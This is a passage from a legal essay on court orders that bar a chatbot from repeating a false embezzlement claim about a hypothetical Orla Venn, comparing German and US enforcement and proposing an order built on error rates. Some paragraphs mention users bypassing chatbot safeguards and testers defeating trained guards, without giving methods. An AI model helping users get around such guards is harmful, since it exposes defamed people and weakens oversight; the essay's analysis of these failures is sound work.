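A developer that has tested a guard on thousands of versions of the accusation, monitors its performance and responds promptly to complaints still breaks the order if one unusual paraphrase gets through, but it can argue that it was not negligent. The argument is much weaker if its only precaution was a ban on the string "Venn was convicted", because anyone could have foreseen that the model's output could be worded differently. It is weaker still once Venn has reported the new wording.

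The maximum fine also depends on how many violations the court counts. If it counted a hundred false answers as separate violations, the maximum would be €25 million. But German courts can treat closely connected acts as one violation, for example when they result from a single lapse. The fine goes to the state, unlike a contractual penalty under a signed undertaking, which usually goes to the person who complained.

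American courts enforce injunctions through criminal and civil contempt. Criminal contempt punishes deliberate disobedience, and the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Civil contempt aims to make someone comply or to compensate the other side. The Supreme Court held in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949) that good intentions are not a defence to civil contempt.

A developer could still avoid civil contempt if the order is unclear about what it bans. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that civil contempt is generally inappropriate if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct. Federal rules also require an injunction to describe the banned acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. A ban on "any equivalent statement" about Venn might therefore be hard to enforce against an insinuation or an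 ambiguous "Yes".

Many federal courts also ask whether the party tried diligently to comply, and some excuse a few violations if it took all reasonable steps. This resembles the German test, but American courts don't all apply it the same way, and a developer would be unwise to treat it as permission for a fixed number of failures.

In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court confirmed that a person can also avoid civil contempt by producing evidence that they are presently unable to obey the order. Developers will find this difficult, because they can always stop a statement by withholding more answers or, ultimately, by switching the product off. The Munich judges observed that people can use the internet perfectly well without AI summaries. A developer can reply that blocking every answer about Venn would be excessive, but that is an objection to the order's breadth and doesn't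 show that the developer is unable to comply. The developer should raise this objection before the judge signs the order, because American courts generally don't let a party reargue an injunction after being accused of violating it.

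## Which orders a developer can comply with

If a developer argues that an order is too broad, it needs to offer the judge a narrower one. Six kinds of narrower order are realistic in Orla Venn's case.

| Order | Guarantee it presupposes | Method that could meet it | Test of compliance | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never output the exact words | Zero probability for a fixed string | Constrained generation, or a text search of each answer | Inspect the rule and search the logs | Venn, because paraphrases get through |
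| Never output the words or an equivalent | A worst-case guarantee about meaning | None known for a general chatbot; verifiers and classifiers come closest | People label a sample of answers, and Venn reports failures | The developer, which risks penalties for errors it can't rule out |
| Never answer questions about Venn | A worst-case guarantee that the product recognises her | A name block, plus a classifier for indirect references | Ask about her by name and by description | Users, the florist and Venn herself |
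| Switch off a feature when a query names Venn | Certainty that the feature never runs on listed spellings | A text search of the query before the model runs | Enter the listed spellings | Users who wanted the feature, and the florist |
| Take stated measures and stay below a maximum error rate | An average-case guarantee | Gates, verifiers and retrieval | An independent tester grades a random sample | The developer pays for the tests, and Venn bears the remaining errors |
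| Repair within a set time after notice | None about answers given before the repair | A blocklist or an updated guard | Compare the dates, then retest the reported question and variations | Venn, who has to find each failure first |

An order to switch off a feature is the most useful to Venn of those a developer can obey perfectly. A search engine could show ordinary links without an AI summary whenever someone types "Orla Venn". The program only has to recognise her name in the query, and the person searching can still find the court reports. But a search for "accountants convicted of embezzlement" would still produce a summary, which might name her. The order suits a search engine better than a chatbot, because the answer is the chatbot's main feature.

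Venn would prefer the ban on equivalents, and German courts interpret a ban on particular words in roughly that way. None of the six orders would affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

An American court has approved an order that requires a developer to maintain stated measures and respond to reported failures. Music publishers had sued Anthropic for copyright infringement, partly over song lyrics in its chatbot's answers. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic agreed to keep its existing filters and apply similar ones to new models. It may change the filters as long as the changes don't materially weaken them. When the publishers report a failure, Anthropic must investigate and reply in writing, either explaining when and how it will fix the problem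 or stating that it won't. The publishers can then return to court.

The order sets no error rate, and its only deadline is that Anthropic must respond "expeditiously". It also deals with lyrics, which are much easier to recognise than a paraphrased accusation. The publishers also asked for a ban on using their lyrics to train future models. Li reports in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy* that the judge refused this ban in March 2025, partly because its scope was too vague for Anthropic to know what it had to do. A judge could refuse a ban on equivalents for the same reason.

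The Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law on sexual images published without consent, is a precedent for a firm deadline. According to *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), it requires platforms to respond to a victim's request within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove duplicates. Software can match copies of an image more easily than rewordings of a claim, so a similar duty for chatbots would need a looser definition of a duplicate.

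In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Lemley and Casey advise courts to order a result, let the company decide how to achieve it, and allow time for testing, because code written in a hurry is often bad. This is good advice for Venn's judge, who might otherwise order unlearning. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), unlearning stopped a model from reproducing stories word for word, but its output still resembled them more than it would have if the model had never learned them. The study warns against treating unlearning as a guarantee of compliance.

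### The argument from impossibility

The developer's lawyers could argue that a court should never ban equivalents at all:

1. A court should order a company to do only what the company is able to do.
2. An order never to make the claim, in any words and after any prompt, requires a worst-case guarantee about meaning.
3. No developer can give that guarantee for a chatbot that goes on answering questions about Venn.
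4. Therefore, a court should not issue that order.

Premise 3 fairly describes current methods. The available proofs cover only fixed strings and some improbable sentences, and determined testers have found ways past the best trained gates. But the premise could become false as methods improve. The theorem about undecidable policies does not rule this out, because nobody has shown that Venn's forbidden set is undecidable.

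Premise 2 depends on what counts as disobeying the order. If a court fines the developer only for carelessness, as in Germany, the order in practice requires only care. An American court that enforces an order through civil contempt may be stricter, because good intentions are no defence there. The argument is therefore stronger in the United States.

The European Union's highest court has rejected something close to premise 1. Austrian courts had ordered an internet provider, UPC Telekabel, to block its customers' access to a website that offered pirated films. The provider objected that people could get around any block, and the subtitle of Wolters Kluwer's *CJEU in UPC Telekabel Wien* calls this a legal order "to do the impossible". The Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-314/12* (2014) held that a court may order the result without specifying the measures, provided that the company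 can avoid penalties by proving it took all reasonable ones. Those measures must at least make access difficult and seriously discourage it, without needlessly depriving users of lawful information.

European data-protection regulators take a similar view of false output about people. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a taskforce concluded in May 2024 that technical difficulty does not excuse a company from its duty of accuracy.

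The NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* criticises OpenAI's position that it can't be responsible for ChatGPT's statements because no human can monitor them in real time. Under that position, a person would have no recourse even if ChatGPT kept repeating the same accusation.

A more defensible version of premise 1 is that courts should not punish a company for failing to do what it could not have done. That version does not support the conclusion, because a court can issue the order now and consider the developer's efforts if the claim reappears.

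### A fine for each violation

One reply to the argument is that a fine can give Venn better protection even if the developer can't guarantee that the model never makes the claim. Suppose users ask 26,000 questions a year about Venn, one answer in 1,000 makes the claim, and the developer is fined €1,000 for each such answer. The developer would expect to pay €26,000 a year. A better guard that halved the failures would save €13,000 a year, so the developer would buy one that cost less than that.

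The fines work only if somebody notices the false answers. If Venn learns of only one in 50, the expected fines fall to €520 a year, and the developer has little reason to buy the guard. A court could compensate by raising the fine to €50,000, which is well within the German maximum.

However, courts don't usually accept that a company may violate an injunction as long as it pays the penalty. Lemley and Casey observe that an injunction effectively sets the cost of the forbidden result as infinite, and that judges would probably be unhappy with a company that budgeted for contempt penalties.

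A more serious problem is that the developer pays a fine for false accusations but not for withholding true answers. Hardly any of its users ask about Venn, so blocking her name would cost it almost nothing, and it would rather do that than buy a guard or pay €26,000. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) notes that the US Supreme Court struck down strict liability for booksellers because excessive caution would restrict what the public could read. A fine for each false answer therefore needs a rule against blocking Venn's name, or the developer will resort to that crude remedy, as OpenAI did for Brian Hood.

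### Withholding every answer about Venn

The other reply is that a developer can always comply by making the chatbot say nothing about Venn. This defeats the argument from impossibility as stated, because premise 3 assumes that the chatbot keeps answering questions about her, and it could stop.

The reply shows that the developer can obey the order, but not that the order is good. As with a name block, clients would not learn that Venn was only a witness. Withholding warnings can also endanger people, and Amer and colleagues argue that a safety assessment should count this harm as well as the harm from forbidden outputs. If a real embezzler obtained a similar order by misleading a court, clients would lose a warning they needed.

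Complying with an order can also harm people outside the lawsuit. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a US government order in June 2026 that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards had prompted the order, and the company restored full access on 1 July after training a classifier to block that method. That case was about national security, but a developer that can't tell the two Orla Venns apart faces a similar choice. If it blocked the claim for both, the florist would lose true answers about herself under an order she had no chance to oppose.

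#### Thousands of orders at once

A developer may be able to tolerate such side effects from one order but not from ten thousand. There were still few libel lawsuits over model output in mid-2026. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on law professor Eugene Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, counted the eighth and ninth in American courts. But a complaint costs far less than a lawsuit, and a developer with a billion users could receive many complaints.

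Suppose a developer is subject to 10,000 orders and runs a separate guard for each one on every answer. If each guard wrongly blocks one unrelated answer in a million, and the errors don't overlap, the guards together block about 1% of all answers. If the developer blocked names, and 50 people shared each one, the blocks would cover half a million people, 490,000 of whom had never complained.

The developer can avoid most of the false blocks by running each guard only in conversations that seem to concern the person it protects. The developer still needs about 30,000 test answers for each person, none of them false, to show with 95% confidence that the model gives at most one false answer in 10,000. Testing for all the orders takes about 300 million answers each time the developer releases a new model.

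Changing the model's weights for each complaint would be riskier. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model from reproducing particular songs and books. Using simple text searches to choose the material to unlearn often suppressed the requested texts only weakly. A more effective selection method suppressed them almost completely, but also damaged the model's output on content nobody had asked to suppress.

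### Blocking after notice

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh argued that an AI company may be liable if it learns of a particular false claim and refuses to act. His proposal doesn't require the company to guarantee that its model never makes the claim. A draft on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, titled *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, explains how the company could respond. The person tells the company what is false and why. The company makes basic checks, such as whether a quoted article exists, and then adds the claim to a table without changing the model. A program checks each answer against the table after the model has written it.

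Volokh expects the filter to block some harmless answers and miss some rewordings. He thinks this is acceptable because the law should require "reasonable steps", which he would treat as enough to avoid liability for knowingly publishing a falsehood. He would not make the company investigate a genuine dispute over a credible source's allegations.

One of Volokh's examples closely resembles Venn's case. A developer might claim that it can build a system that does well on the bar exam but can't build a filter that checks whether an answer links a particular name to an embezzlement conviction. Volokh thinks courts should require the developer to prove this. That seems right, since only the developer can run the necessary tests. But he was too optimistic in expecting such a filter to be "fairly reliable". The checkers tested since then still confuse accusations with denials, so the developer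 should have to publish error rates for both.

Legal scholars disagree about whether this kind of liability is enough. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing defamation law can deal with language models by holding a company liable when a defective design causes the false statement. A Jotwell review of Volokh's article notes that some private people might win negligence claims even if the company had received no notice. That would help Venn sue over the answers her clients saw before she knew about them.

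Binns and a co-author (2024) are more sceptical of libel law, because it differs between countries and focuses on damages rather than on preventing future falsehoods. They see more promise in data-protection rights to correction and erasure, but concede that researchers have not settled whether companies can comply with them. They also doubt that remedies for individuals will be enough. Venn's case supports that doubt, because notice and blocking protect only people who find out what the chatbot tells others about them.

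### A tolerated error rate

Amer and colleagues recommend replacing a rule of the form "never output X", where X is defined by meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate. The new rule should specify the pattern of use and the adversary that the rate applies to, and who reviews the mistakes. In Venn's case, existing guards' mistakes are reason enough to follow this advice, whether or not Amer and colleagues' theorem applies.

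In her case, such a rule might allow one false answer in 10,000 when ordinary users ask about her, and one in 100 when skilled testers spend ten hours trying to obtain the claim. The developer can check the first rate with a random sample. The second is harder to interpret because testers learn from each attempt, so the results are not independent. Even so, specifying the hours of testing gives the court much more information than a promise that the guard is "robust".

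Courts can work with numerical limits. Lemley and Casey imagine an order requiring a self-driving car to stop if the chance that a pedestrian will step into the intersection exceeds 0.2%. But judges may hesitate to use such limits in defamation cases. At 26,000 questions a year, a limit of one in 10,000 would allow two or three false accusations a year, and a judge who has just found the accusation unlawful may not want to appear to permit any.

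An order can instead require the developer to pay the court a fine only if its error rate exceeds the limit. Each false answer is still unlawful, and Venn can still demand a repair and sue for any damage, so this order protects her more than one that only limits the error rate.

### When a user works to extract the claim

Any such limit depends on which answers count. Google has argued that Robby Starbuck's lawsuit depends largely on whether he "himself elicited at least some" of the false statements, according to Mind Matters (2025), a commentary site that rejects the argument. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, examine the related question of whether developers face any legal risk from harmful outputs they find by testing their own models.

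Volokh thinks deliberate evasion of filters matters little for defamation, because most of the damage comes from people who look up a name to get accurate information. Few others will bother to defeat a filter, and those who do will probably know that the result is unreliable.

This is a good reason not to fine the developer when someone instructs the chatbot to accuse Venn or deliberately defeats its safeguards. But the word "elicited" is too broad, since every answer responds to a user. Someone who asks "Why did Orla Venn go to prison?" may believe the rumour, and a false answer would confirm it. Questions from Venn's lawyer should also count if an ordinary client might have asked them, even though the lawyer already knows the truth.

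The developer should have to show that the user extracted the claim, because it has the record of the conversation. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* recommends keeping logs of prompts, outputs and moderation decisions as evidence of good faith. An extracted answer is still a useful warning, since the same weakness may affect answers to ordinary questions.

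### A model order for Orla Venn

The following order combines stated measures, an error rate and repair after notice:

A developer could comply with an order that requires specific precautions and limits how often its chatbot makes a false claim. Suppose the claim is that Orla Venn, an accountant who testified at an embezzlement trial, was convicted of embezzlement. The order would cover any answer that a reasonable reader of the whole conversation would understand that way, in any wording or language. It would not cover answers that report the accusation and reject it, answers clearly about another Orla Venn, or stories that no reasonable reader would take as fact. The company would have to check every answer that names or clearly describes Venn before the user sees it. If in doubt, it could show this text instead: "Orla Venn, the accountant, was a witness at an embezzlement trial. She has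 no conviction for embezzlement." It could not refuse all questions about people called Orla Venn. In ordinary use, no more than one in 10,000 answers about Venn could make the false claim, and an independent tester would have to confirm this with 95% confidence within 60 days and again before the release of each new model. Within two working days of receiving a report that includes the conversation, the company would have to block the answer and its obvious rewordings, or explain in writing why the order does not cover it. The company would breach the order if it omitted a step, exceeded the limit or missed a deadline, but a single false answer would not be a breach. If the company showed that a user obtained an answer by requesting the accusation or defeating safeguards, that answer would not count towards the limit, but the company would have to test whether ordinary questions produce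 it too. Anyone affected by the order, including another Orla Venn, could ask the court to change it.

The tester could draw 30,000 questions at random, with repeats, from those that users asked about Venn in the past year. If one answer failed, the tester would need about 47,000 questions in total to support the same limit. People would have to grade the doubtful answers, because an automated checker might make the same mistakes as the guard.

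A German court might not issue this order, because Venn can ask for a simple ban there. The parties could still agree to it, as Anthropic and the publishers agreed on filters. In the United States, a judge would probably want a trial to establish first that the claim is defamatory, and a court that follows the Texas rule might refuse even then.

Four of the ten outputs test the wording:

| | Output | Does the order cover it? | Reason |
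|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "Yes", after the user asks whether Venn was convicted of embezzlement | Yes | Clause 1 refers to the whole conversation. |
| 6 | "A blog post reported that Venn was convicted, but she was only a witness." | No | Clause 2 protects corrections. |
| 8 | "The accountant in the trial went to prison." | Only if the conversation shows that it means Venn | Clause 1 depends on what a reasonable reader would understand. |
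| 10 | "Venn appeared in court over the embezzlement and left her firm soon afterwards." | Probably not | A reader could conclude that she had only testified. |

The sentence about the accountant in the trial is the hardest for the developer, because clause 3 requires a check only if the answer clearly describes Venn. Her neighbours might recognise her in a conversation that does not trigger the guard. The sentence about her leaving the firm is more open to dispute. If Venn reported it, the company could reply that clause 1 does not cover it, and she could ask the judge to decide.
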